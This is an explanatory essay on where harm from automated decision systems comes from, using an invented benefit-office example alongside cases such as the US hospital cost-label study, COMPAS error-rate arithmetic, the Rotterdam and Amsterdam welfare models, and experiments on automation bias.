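# Sources of harm from automated decision systems: faulty outputs, faulty use, and how they combine

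## What automated decision systems are and where harm can enter

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or gives a score or recommendation that someone else uses to decide. Welfare offices use such systems to choose which claims to investigate, courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, banks to grant or refuse credit, and employers to sort job applications. The organisation that builds the system is the developer, and the organisation that uses it on people is the deployer. The decider, if there is one, is the human who makes or signs the decision after seeing the output.

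Ezzell (2025), in *Potential Harms and Mitigation Practices for Automated Decision-making and Generative AI*, a guide from the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, uses a narrower definition, keeping the term "automated decision" for results that come about "without the direct involvement of a human being". The wider definition is more useful for tracing harm, because many systems involve a person near the end. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, calls a loan decision partly automated when a bank employee makes it after reading a credit assessment. He argues that many of the risks are similar to those of full automation, since people may simply follow the computer's advice, which psychologists call automation bias.

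### One claim, from old records to appeal

The welfare office in this example is invented, as are the figures given for it below. A woman who works irregular shifts claims a monthly housing benefit, and the office uses software to flag claims that may contain an overpayment.

The chain starts years before she applies, with the office's past records of incomes, addresses, household sizes and investigation results. Some entries are wrong or out of date, and the investigation results cover only the people whom investigators chose to look at. From these records the developer picks a label, the recorded outcome that the software will learn to predict. A natural choice is "proven overpayment", which is only a proxy for the fraud the office wants to find, since many overpayments come from a clerk's mistake or a late payslip. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives a similar example from hiring. If a company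 defines a good employee as one who is rarely late, it disadvantages people who live far from work, however well they do the job.

Next, during training, the software searches the old claims for combinations of facts that were associated with the label. In this office, one of those facts is a fluctuating income. The pattern is real, but the software will also count it against every shift worker who reports her pay correctly.

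The system then gives her claim a score of 63 on a scale from 0 to 100. This is above the office's threshold of 60, so the system flags the claim. A flag is an output that marks a case for investigation, refusal or stricter treatment. Managers chose the threshold, probably with their staff's monthly capacity in mind, and nothing in the data requires it to be 60.

A caseworker reviews the flag. She may have the whole file or only the number, and she may have an hour or five minutes. She can accept the system's recommendation or override it, and either choice can be wrong. Suppose she wrongly accepts it, and the office suspends the payment until the claimant proves her income. How much harm follows now depends on how the office responds to a flag, which is outside the software. The claimant may lose her flat because of the suspension, whereas if the office had only requested two payslips, the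 same mistake would have taken a morning of her time.

An appeal is the last chance to correct the error. It works only if the claimant learns that she was flagged, understands why, and has enough money to live on until someone hears her case. If she gives up, the office may record the case as a successful investigation, and the next version of the software may be trained on that record.

Complaints can also fail to expose a fault. In Arkansas, an algorithm used answers to a health questionnaire to set the hours of home care that disabled people received under Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that the software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and got the calculation wrong for more than 19 per cent of beneficiaries. People complained throughout, but neither the agency nor the vendor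 found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

### What a threshold does to people

Say the invented office runs 10,000 claims through its software in a year, and 500 of them really contain an overpayment. A false positive is a person wrongly flagged; a false negative is a person wrongly not flagged. The office could have set its threshold higher or lower:

| Threshold | Claims flagged | Overpaid and flagged | Correct but flagged (false positives) | Overpaid but not flagged (false negatives) | Correct and not flagged |
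|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 9,400 |
| 60 | 800 | 350 | 450 | 150 | 9,050 |
| 40 | 2,000 | 450 | 1,550 | 50 | 7,950 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 40 catches 250 more overpayments but also flags 1,450 more people whose claims were correct. Better software could reduce both kinds of error, while moving the threshold reduces one by increasing the other. How many wrongly flagged people to accept for each extra overpayment caught is not a technical question.

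Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. At a threshold of 60, the office sorts 94 per cent of claims correctly, but it would sort 95 per cent correctly if it flagged none. A more informative figure for claimants is the share of flags that fall on correct claims, which is 450 of 800, or over half.

A false positive alone is therefore not evidence of defective software. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper on policing (Relins and Birks, 2026), makes the general point that every estimate of this kind has some rate of error. Safety depends on whether anyone knows that rate, which direction the errors fall in, and whether the rate is acceptable given what happens to people when the estimate is wrong.

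### Faulty output, faulty use, and both at once

An output is faulty when it is wrong as an estimate or a calculation. The office's output would be faulty if its payroll import counted fortnightly wages twice, or if its scores for shift workers were higher than their actual record of overpayments warranted. The care hours in Arkansas were also faulty.

A sound output can still lead to harm. In the table, claims that score between 60 and 80 contain an overpayment about three times in ten (150 out of 500). A caseworker who reads a score of 63 as a 63 per cent chance of an overpayment roughly doubles the true figure, because of her own mistake or poor training. Hoffmann describes a partly similar real case, in which the harm could occur even if the score were accurate. NarxCare gives US doctors and pharmacists a score for a patient's risk of opioid misuse. Its vendor presents the score as one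 input among others, but doctors who fear losing their licence for over-prescribing rely on it heavily, and patients in chronic pain have struggled to get the medication they need.

When both faults are present, their effects multiply. Suppose that at a threshold of 60 the reviewers clear 80 per cent of the false positives, so that 90 people with correct claims still lose their payments. If the payroll error then doubles the false positives to 900, and the overloaded reviewers clear only 40 per cent, 540 people wrongly lose their payments. That is six times as many, because the software fault alone would have doubled the number and the weaker review alone would have tripled it.

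Something similar happened with an English test for UK visas. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to catch people who sat the exam for others, and according to Hoffmann the software flagged 97 per cent of recordings over three years. Two employees had to agree before a result counted as invalid. They declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and the rest questionable. The government then cancelled visas and began deportations. The review kept some flagged tests from being declared invalid, but a flag rate of 97 per cent ought to have stopped the whole exercise.

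Some cases don't fit this scheme well. Hoffmann has a separate category, integration harm, for systems that work as intended but cause harm because of the setting in which they are used. Starbucks used scheduling software that matched shifts to expected customer traffic, and workers' hours swung from week to week, often at short notice. The software produced the schedules the company had asked for, and the fault lay in that request. This is perhaps closest to faulty use, but by the deployer rather than the person operating the software.

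### Fixed rules and learned models

The office did not need a learned model. It could have written a rule: investigate any claim where declared income has changed by more than 30 per cent in three months. As Relins and Birks put the distinction, conventional software follows predetermined rules that anyone with the code can trace, while a learned model estimates a probability from regularities in past cases. (A trained model also returns the same score for the same input, as a rule, until someone retrains it. The difference is that nobody wrote its reasons down.)

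Rule-based systems have their own weaknesses. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers built expert systems, programs that held specialists' knowledge as explicit rules. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes two problems with them. The rules did not always fit a messy world, and getting the knowledge out of experts took a lot of time and money. Learning from data avoids the second problem and eases the first, but it produces patterns that no one chose. Being able to trace a calculation also protects people only if somebody does so, and in Arkansas that took a court case.

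### Where the person stands

Systems also differ in how much they leave to a human. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, drawn from a public collection of reported AI harms, separate three levels. A system may act without simultaneous human oversight, act while a human watches and can override it, or suggest a decision that a human can accept or reject. The third level is decision support, and the benefit office's system belongs there as long as the caseworker looks at each flag before payment stops.

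*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale with a fourth level for tools that remain under a person's control. Its codebook counts a person as in the loop only if someone approves or carries out each case before it takes effect. Under this rule, an office that automatically suspends payments at a threshold has nobody in the loop, even if it employs caseworkers to handle complaints.

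Allmendinger and colleagues coded the incidents for whether a person stands between the system's act and those it harms, but they report no totals for this. They do report where the harm first arose in 1,901 incidents that they matched to companies' filings with the US securities regulator. Leaving aside seven incidents, the harm arose in the system's own output or behaviour in 1,107 cases (58 per cent), in people's interaction with the system in 472 (25 per cent), and in wider effects on markets, institutions or society in 315 (17 per cent).

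The 58 per cent can include cases where a person was also at fault, such as a careless reviewer approving a wrong output, because the coders recorded only the first place where harm arose. The sample also doesn't represent welfare offices and courts well, since five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76 per cent of it. Hoffmann, who took a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database and allowed several mechanisms per incident, linked 89 of them to AI failures, more than to any other mechanism. Both counts rely on press reports, and the press is more likely to cover a chatbot threatening a student than a caseworker with five minutes per file. Faulty outputs are the most common recorded source of harm, but it is still unclear whether they are the most common source overall.

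### What people lose, and what scale adds

The harms from automated decisions are mostly ordinary losses, which Ezzell groups as loss of opportunity (a hiring tool that drops candidates by birth year), economic loss (credit denied to everyone in certain neighbourhoods), social detriment (distress over a decision based on incorrect data), and loss of liberty or life (a reoffending score that lengthens a prison sentence). These losses often occur together. A claimant whose benefit is suspended loses money first, then perhaps her home, and in the meantime her neighbours may hear that she is under investigation for fraud. Ezzell also cautions that human decisions are fallible, so a harm from software may or may not be worse than what people suffered without it.

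If 20 caseworkers share 10,000 claims, one who misreads the payslip rule gets only her own caseload of about 500 wrong, and there is a fair chance that a colleague will notice. If the same misreading is built into the software, it affects all 10,000 claims in the same direction, and a claimant who reapplies in the hope of a different official meets the same error. Relins and Birks count this among the well-established reasons for concern about AI in policing. Scale also has an advantage, because a developer can correct a software error once for everybody and anyone who examines the totals can detect it. Hoffmann notes that nobody examined the totals in the English-test case.

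### From scores to written recommendations

For a long time, these systems produced a number or a flag. Large language models, which generate text in response to written instructions, are changing that. Relins and Birks describe a push to use them to draft police reports, triage demand and summarise intelligence. In the benefit office, the caseworker would see two paragraphs instead of a 63. They would cover the claimant's varying income and a change she reported late in March, with a recommendation to suspend her benefit until she sends proof.

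Relins and Birks think a fluent summary is much harder to check than a score, because it reads like a note from a colleague rather than something to evaluate. A summary can mislead by omission even when every sentence in it is true, and the reasons a model gives often do not match the factors that produced its answer. They argue that to find an error, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out herself, in which case the software has saved her no work.

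This seems somewhat exaggerated. When the text ends in a yes or no recommendation, an office can still count how often the recommendation was right and fill in a table like the one above. A caseworker can also check a stated date against the file much faster than she could write the summary. Omissions are harder to catch, because she would have to read the file to find them. Relins and Birks also base their case on how the models work rather than on a count of errors in police files.

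The child-welfare practitioners who co-wrote *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) were more hopeful. They saw potential in models that infer signals and the likely course of a case from its documents, especially compared with risk models that return a single prediction. They did not think the models could replicate how a caseworker reaches a decision, and the paper argues for keeping human discretion at the centre.

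### Four views of where the harm comes from

On one view, harm starts in the data and the learning procedure, so the output is wrong before anyone reads it. On a second, it comes from people who trust the output too much or use it for the wrong purpose. On a third, which competes with the second, people do more harm by overruling a sound model than by following it. On a fourth, harm comes from a fault in the system combining with a fault in its use.

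## The view that harm starts in the data and the learning procedure

The main reason to look for the source of harm in the model first is that caseworkers can only react to the scores it gives them. If those scores are too high for shift workers, careful and careless caseworkers start from the same wrong number, and so do caseworkers in every other office that bought the software.

An early version of this idea appears in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), where Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminated against some people in favour of others. They sorted biases by origin. Two kinds are present before the system is used. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the people who commission the system, and technical bias comes from the limits of the design. The third kind, emergent bias, appears only in use, often because the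 users or their circumstances have changed.

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) applied this kind of argument to systems that learn from records, and concluded that eliminating prejudice would not be enough. In Zuiderveen Borgesius's summary, a developer can discriminate unintentionally through the choice of what to predict, the labels on past cases, the way those cases are collected, the facts about a person that the model uses, and proxies. Proxies are seemingly neutral facts, such as a postcode, that reveal which group someone belongs to.

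Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, give a fuller list, ordered by the stage at which each fault enters. They dislike the phrase "biased data" because it implies that data is a finished object and hides the choices that produced it. In their opening example, a researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. Adding records of more women improves the model. Her colleague has a model that rates job applicants, trained on scores that people gave to earlier candidates, and it marks women down. Adding more women changes nothing here, because the new records carry the same slanted human ratings as the old ones. The two models had the same symptom but needed different repairs because the causes differed. The view is therefore testable, because if a harm starts at a given point in the model's making, a change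 at that point should reduce it.

### How each fault gets in

**Historical patterns.** A model can do harm even when its data describe the world correctly. Suresh and Guttag's example is word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words and that software computes from large amounts of text. They tie "nurse" to women and "engineer" to men, because the texts do. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that, in the 1980s, built a program to sort applications and based it on its own past admissions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the selectors apparently had before it. (Suresh and Guttag might file this one under measurement, since the label was a human judgement. They allow their categories to overlap.)

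**Unrepresentative samples.** A model is less reliable for people who are rare in its training data. The developer may have collected data in one city and sold the product in another, or may have sampled only people who were easy to reach. Even a representative sample can cause this problem. If 5 per cent of the adults in a medical dataset are pregnant, the model has few examples of pregnancy to learn from. ImageNet, a widely used training set of 1.2 million photographs, took about 45 per cent of its pictures from the United States and 1 per cent from China. Models trained on it were much worse at recognising bridegrooms in pictures from Pakistan or India.

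**Proxy labels and uneven measurement.** Any proxy label leaves something out, as grades do when they stand in for student success in a university's predictions. A proxy does more damage when its link to what it stands for differs between groups. Suresh and Guttag imagine factories where managers count workers' errors, and the most strictly monitored factory records the most errors even if its work is no worse. Arrests are a similarly uneven proxy for crime, because police patrol some neighbourhoods far more than others.

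In the **selective labels** problem, the outcome is missing for everyone who was treated in a particular way. A court finds out whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if a judge releases him, just as the benefit office had results only for the claims it investigated. The gaps are not random. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in courts, that judges also see things the data leave out, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. Suppose judges release young defendants only when something unrecorded counts in their favor. The young defendants with known outcomes are then less likely to reoffend than those still in jail, and a model trained on them will underestimate the risk for young defendants in general. More records of the same kind would not help, because the court would need outcomes for defendants the judges would not have released.

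**Pooling unlike groups.** Using a single model assumes that a fact means the same thing for everyone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that a tool can overestimate how likely women with convictions are to reoffend if it treats them like men. The remedy here is to include gender as an input, although many people would first try excluding it.

**The objective and the threshold.** Training minimizes a model's average error, and a group that makes up 5 per cent of the cases usually has little weight in that average. Suresh and Guttag report that training methods that protect the privacy of people in the data, and methods that shrink a model to run on cheaper hardware, lose accuracy mostly on the rarer kinds of case. The threshold is a separate choice, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether courts need a lower one for violent crimes.

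Testing can also fail to catch a faulty model. Commercial face-analysis tools passed tests for years despite performing far worse on dark-skinned women, because these women made up only 7.4 and 4.4 per cent of the images in two common test sets. Suresh and Guttag treat this as a separate source of harm, which they call evaluation bias.

The last of their seven sources, deployment bias, is outside the model. It arises when people use a system for a purpose other than the one its developers built and tested it for, as when courts use a score for the risk of reoffending to help set sentence lengths. So even the most detailed catalogue supporting this view includes a kind of harm that a sound model can cause.

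### Cost as a label for illness

The best evidence for this view comes from US hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Outside researchers usually see only a system's outputs, but these researchers also had its inputs, the label it predicted, and records of the patients' later outcomes.

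The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used one year's insurance claims to score each patient for the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their own doctor, who considered whether to enrol them. The researchers compared how ill Black and white patients were at the same score.

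At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also indicated that Black patients were sicker. The researchers simulated a fairer cut-off for the programme by replacing healthier white patients just above it with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatic group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

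The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted the next year's medical costs well, as its developer had trained it to do. At the median score, Black patients went on to have $5,147 in medical costs and white patients $4,995, so anyone who checked the scores against costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

The problem was using cost to measure need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Poorer patients find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, even with insurance, and many Black patients have reason to distrust the health system. In one trial they cite, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.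 A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are, and improving its accuracy would not correct this.

If that account is right, a change of label should change who gets help, with everything else left alone. The researchers trained three new models on the same patients with the same method, each for a different label, and looked at the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest:

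| Label the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could reasonably defend any of the three models to a client, but the last selects nearly twice the share of Black patients that the first does.

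The developer repeated the main analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The developer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent to 7,758. The reduction was calculated by rescoring existing data, so it shows how the scores would change, not how many more people got a nurse.

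The company, Optum, was less agreeable in public. In a news report collected by the AI Incident Database, it thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", because the cost model was only one of many elements and the doctor's expertise was the most important. The study had measured the effect of the doctors' decisions. The doctors had the files and the authority to correct the scores, but they corrected them very little. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Picking the sickest patients at each score level would have given 26.9 per cent.

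New York's financial and health regulators wrote to Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, in 2019, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. Researchers have since used the case as a standard test. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, for example, describes a method for spotting a distorted label early. Its developers report that the method could identify the least biased of the three labels from the records of 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of those available.

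The study's measure of health, a count of chronic conditions, is itself a proxy because it records diagnoses, and Suresh and Guttag point out that doctors underdiagnose some conditions in some groups. If that happened here, the real gap in health was probably wider than the study found. The study also relies on the assumption, shared by the health systems, that the sickest patients gain the most from the programme.

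### COMPAS and the arithmetic of error rates

The source of harm was clear in the health case, but it is not clear in the best-known dispute in this field, which concerns COMPAS. This commercial tool scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and US courts and parole boards use it in decisions about bail, parole and sometimes sentences. In 2016, Larson, Mattu and colleagues at the newsroom ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which followed defendants in Broward County, Florida, for two years. Among those who were not rearrested, the tool had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, against 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who were rearrested, it had rated 28 per cent of Black defendants as low risk, against 48 per cent of white defendants.

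Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a given rating meant much the same for both groups. In ProPublica's own data, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants with a medium or high rating were rearrested. These percentages are the tool's precision for each group, the share of flags that turn out to be right.

Both sides' numbers were correct. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that they could hardly have been different, and the proof takes only a few lines. In a group of N people, p is the base rate, the share who reoffend. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag, and FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. PPV is the precision.

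- The number of correct flags is N × p × (1 − FNR).
- The number of wrong flags is N × (1 − p) × FPR.
- By the definition of precision, there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong flags for every correct one.

Dividing the second line by the first and setting the result equal to the third gives

FPR = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) ÷ PPV) × (1 − FNR).

Within a group, any three of these quantities determine the fourth: base rate, precision, false negative rate and false positive rate. If two groups have different base rates and the tool has the same precision and false negative rate for both, its false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are tools whose flags are all correct or all wrong.

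In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 defendants. In both groups, the tool flags 60 per cent of reoffenders, and 60 per cent of the people it flags go on to reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Do not reoffend but flagged | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

Someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. If the court requires equal false positive rates and keeps precision at 60 per cent, it could try to raise group B's false positive rate to 40 per cent. That would require 280 wrong flags and 420 correct ones, which is impossible because only 300 people in group B reoffend. Lowering group A's rate to 17 per cent would mean about 86 wrong flags and 129 correct ones, so the tool would miss 74 per cent of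 group A's reoffenders, compared with 40 per cent of group B's. The court could instead give up equal precision, but then a flagged person's likelihood of reoffending would depend on their group.

In Broward County the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. With these base rates and the precision and false negative rates above, the formula gives the false positive rates that ProPublica reported, 45 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants.

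This complicates the first view, because a large gap in wrongful flags can appear without any coding error, and engineering can't remove it while the recorded base rates differ and the prediction is imperfect. Anyone who blames the model has to say which kind of equality it should have met. COMPAS is still open to criticism, because the base rates are rates of rearrest, which uneven policing can affect, and because the tool isn't very accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, that measured how often each tool gave a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. The results ranged from 64 to 73 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

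### Does fairness cost accuracy?

A developer who wants more equal results can require the model's predictions to meet a fairness constraint, such as equal false positive rates for two groups. Critics usually object that the model then makes more mistakes, and that in a criminal court some of those mistakes lead to the release of defendants who go on to hurt someone.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that this objection measures errors against the wrong standard. Courts want to know about crime, but the records show rearrests. If policing distorts rearrest figures, it also distorts any accuracy measured on them, and a fairness constraint that seems to make the model less accurate may make it better at predicting crime.

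Suppose, for example, that 40 per cent of people in each of two groups commit another crime, and police arrest three-quarters of the offenders in the first group and half of those in the second. The records will show base rates of 30 and 20 per cent. A model that fits the records well will wrongly rate the first group as more dangerous. A constraint that evens out the ratings will make the model somewhat less accurate at predicting rearrest, but could make it more accurate at predicting crime.

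Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also separate the bias already in the COMPAS data from the bias that a model adds. They use causal methods, which try to isolate the effect of race from the effects of other differences between defendants, and find that common models widen the racial gap found in the data. These models include the kind of regression they take COMPAS to be. If so, the claim that a model only mirrors society understates how much the model adds to the bias.

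I find the logical point convincing and the conclusion about COMPAS less so. How much a constraint helps depends on how much of the gap in rearrests comes from policing, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that reliable figures exist only for who gets arrested, not for who commits crimes. They are right that this leaves a real difference in offending between the groups unproven, but equality is unproven too. If part of the gap reflects a real difference, a constraint that removes the whole gap goes too far. The formula above holds for any label, so the conflict between error rates disappears only if the true base rates are the same.

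A narrower repair is to change which inputs the model uses. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, which also revisits the hospital case, argues that giving a model more information can make it worse when the label is distorted. For example, a model may be trained on arrests in order to predict crime. A person's address may predict arrest well because of where police patrol, but predict crime badly. Removing the address would then make the model better at predicting crime, even though it would predict arrests less accurately.

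### Equally accurate models that disagree about people

Beyond these effects on groups, individuals face a problem that researchers call predictive multiplicity. For most prediction tasks, several models are equally accurate overall but give different answers about particular people. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote the claim, from recent legal scholarship by Black, Koepke and colleagues, that such models almost always exist.

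The benefit office from the previous section shows how far this could go. At a threshold of 60, its software got 600 of 10,000 claims wrong: 450 false positives and 150 false negatives. A second model could make the same number of each kind of mistake on entirely different claims. The two models would then disagree about 1,200 claimants, and the second would not have flagged any of the 450 people the first wrongly flagged. Real models trained on the same records agree much more often. But small choices, such as how to fill in a missing payslip or which random starting point to use in training, can still move some people across the threshold.

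When a claimant loses her benefit after a model flags her, the office cannot honestly tell her that the data required the flag, because another model that fitted the data just as well would not have produced it. Multiplicity also gives developers a choice, whether or not they realize they are making one when they stop at the first good model. If many models are equally accurate, some of them probably treat groups more equally than others, and a developer can choose one of those without losing accuracy.

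### Rotterdam

The view is harder to apply to welfare fraud than to hospital care because there is no obvious better label. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a learned model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and it sent an average of about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people to investigators each year. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model, its code and its training data, which the city released by mistake.

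The model combined 500 small decision trees and used 315 facts about each person, including age, language, relationships and caseworkers' comments on appearance. Its training label recorded whether an earlier investigation had found a breach of the rules, deliberate or not.

Nearly every fault in Suresh and Guttag's catalogue appears in this case. About 880 of the training cases should have been people under 27, but only 52 were. Age was nevertheless the model's most important input, and the model gave young people higher scores based on those 52 cases. The labels were selective, since only people the city had investigated had one. Some were investigated after a random draw, some after an anonymous tip, and some in themed sweeps, such as one of all the young men on welfare in a neighbourhood. About half of the training cases contained a breach, compared with 21 per cent in the city's random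 sample. Lighthouse Reports explains that if tips uncover more breaches than sweeps, and more of the tips happen to concern women, the model will learn to associate women with breaches even if men break the rules just as often.

The journalists measured the effect of a single fact by making two copies of the data, giving everyone one value for that fact in the first copy and a different value in the second, and running both through the model. With everything else unchanged, poor Dutch language skills made a person about 2.2 times as likely to score in the top tenth, and being a woman made a person 1.25 times as likely. An invented profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to score in the top tenth as a single Dutch man.

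These figures don't show how often the model flagged people wrongly. The city withheld the labels, so Lighthouse Reports could not compare error rates, and it acknowledges that some groups may break the rules more often. Even if they do, there is still a case against the model, because it barely worked. The city's own evaluation found it 50 per cent better than picking people at random. If that refers to the share of investigations that find something, about 32 in 100 would do so instead of 21, and the other 68 people would be investigated for nothing. Some investigations included a home visit in which officials reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

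Rotterdam had also noticed the bias. It changed the model's inputs four times but could not remove the bias, and it suspended the model in 2021.

### Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to remove bias from its model before using it, while Rotterdam was repairing one already in use. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported on Amsterdam's project in June 2025. After the national scandal over childcare benefits, the city set out to build a fair model, Smart Check, to select welfare applications for investigation. The developers used only 15 inputs, left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a type of model whose workings a person can inspect. They also consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients, and the council opposed the project.

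The first version still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. The team reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence on the model and others less, and the gap shrank in tests. In 2023 the city ran a pilot on real applications, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than the caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city dropped the model that November.

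Some biased models can be repaired. Obermeyer and colleagues removed most of a large bias by changing one column of data. This was possible because the hospital had already recorded the illnesses of all its patients, whether or not the software had picked them, and those records were closer to what it wanted. Amsterdam had no such column. All it knew about wrongful claims came from past investigations, and reweighting these records changes how much each one counts without making any of them a better measure of who breaks the rules. The correction was also fitted to past cases, and the new applicants may have been different from the earlier ones. Because the pilot was small, part of the reversal could also be chance.

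A welfare office can get better labels only by investigating people at random. Rotterdam investigated some people this way but mixed the results with those from tips and sweeps. Keeping the random cases separate would have given the city a fair test of its model, but it would also have meant more home visits to people nobody suspected.

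## The view that harm comes from trusting the output too much or using it for the wrong purpose

Anyone who attributes the harm to how people use the output would start with the doctors in the US hospital study, who did little to correct the software's scores. Many deployers have a person review the model's output to catch mistakes, but this safeguard doesn't work if the reviewer approves everything. A sound output can also do harm when someone uses it to answer a different question from the one it addresses.

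Much of the vocabulary comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways people deal with automation. Use is an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads operators to monitor or decide badly. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often after too many false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a task without considering what this leaves the human to do. Later researchers study a reluctance related to disuse, called algorithm aversion, which is the subject of the next section.

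"Misuse" here implies no bad intent and, unlike the everyday word, excludes using an output for the wrong purpose. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. A manager who allows only five minutes per file has therefore contributed to the caseworker's over-reliance.

### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Automation bias can mean trusting a system when it gives no warning, as well as when it gives advice, despite available evidence to the contrary. The classic experiment, reported in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment with the same design and gives fuller figures.

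Eighty students each flew eight simulated trials of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the gauges and the map were always right but that the aid could make mistakes. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

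An error of omission is a failure to act because the aid gives no prompt. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the six events it did not announce, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. An error of commission is following a wrong instruction. Students did this 65 per cent of the time, although they could have seen that the instruction was wrong by glancing at the gauges or the map. Only one student made no errors of commission, and almost a quarter made all six.

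The aid still helped on balance:

| Events | Number | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid was wrong | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid outperformed those with it, but this was true only of the events where the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the aid led its users to about eleven correct responses they would otherwise have missed and about six errors they would otherwise have avoided. On these figures, it would have stopped being worthwhile once it failed on roughly one event in five, assuming people kept relying on it as before. That calculation treats all errors as equal, though, and resetting two gauges promptly does not make up for missing an engine fire.

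The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 81 per cent of the time when the true figure was about 94 per cent. Yet they followed it against instruments that they knew to be perfect. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. The errors look less like the result of too much trust in the software than of a decision, perhaps barely conscious, to stop looking at the instruments.

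### Why people go along with a wrong output

One mechanism is anchoring, in which seeing a number pulls a person's later estimates towards it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an estimate from working detection software on the screen.

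On average, the second estimate fell about halfway between the person's first estimate and the software's. An expert who first estimated 20 per cent and then saw the software's estimate of 40 would typically end up near 30. That shift could affect treatment, because one common DNA test needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells. If the true figure was 20, the expert would now wrongly place the sample above that threshold.

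Averaging your estimate with an adviser's is reasonable if the adviser is about as good as you are and reached its estimate independently. But the experts also moved towards the software's estimate when it was poor, although they moved less.

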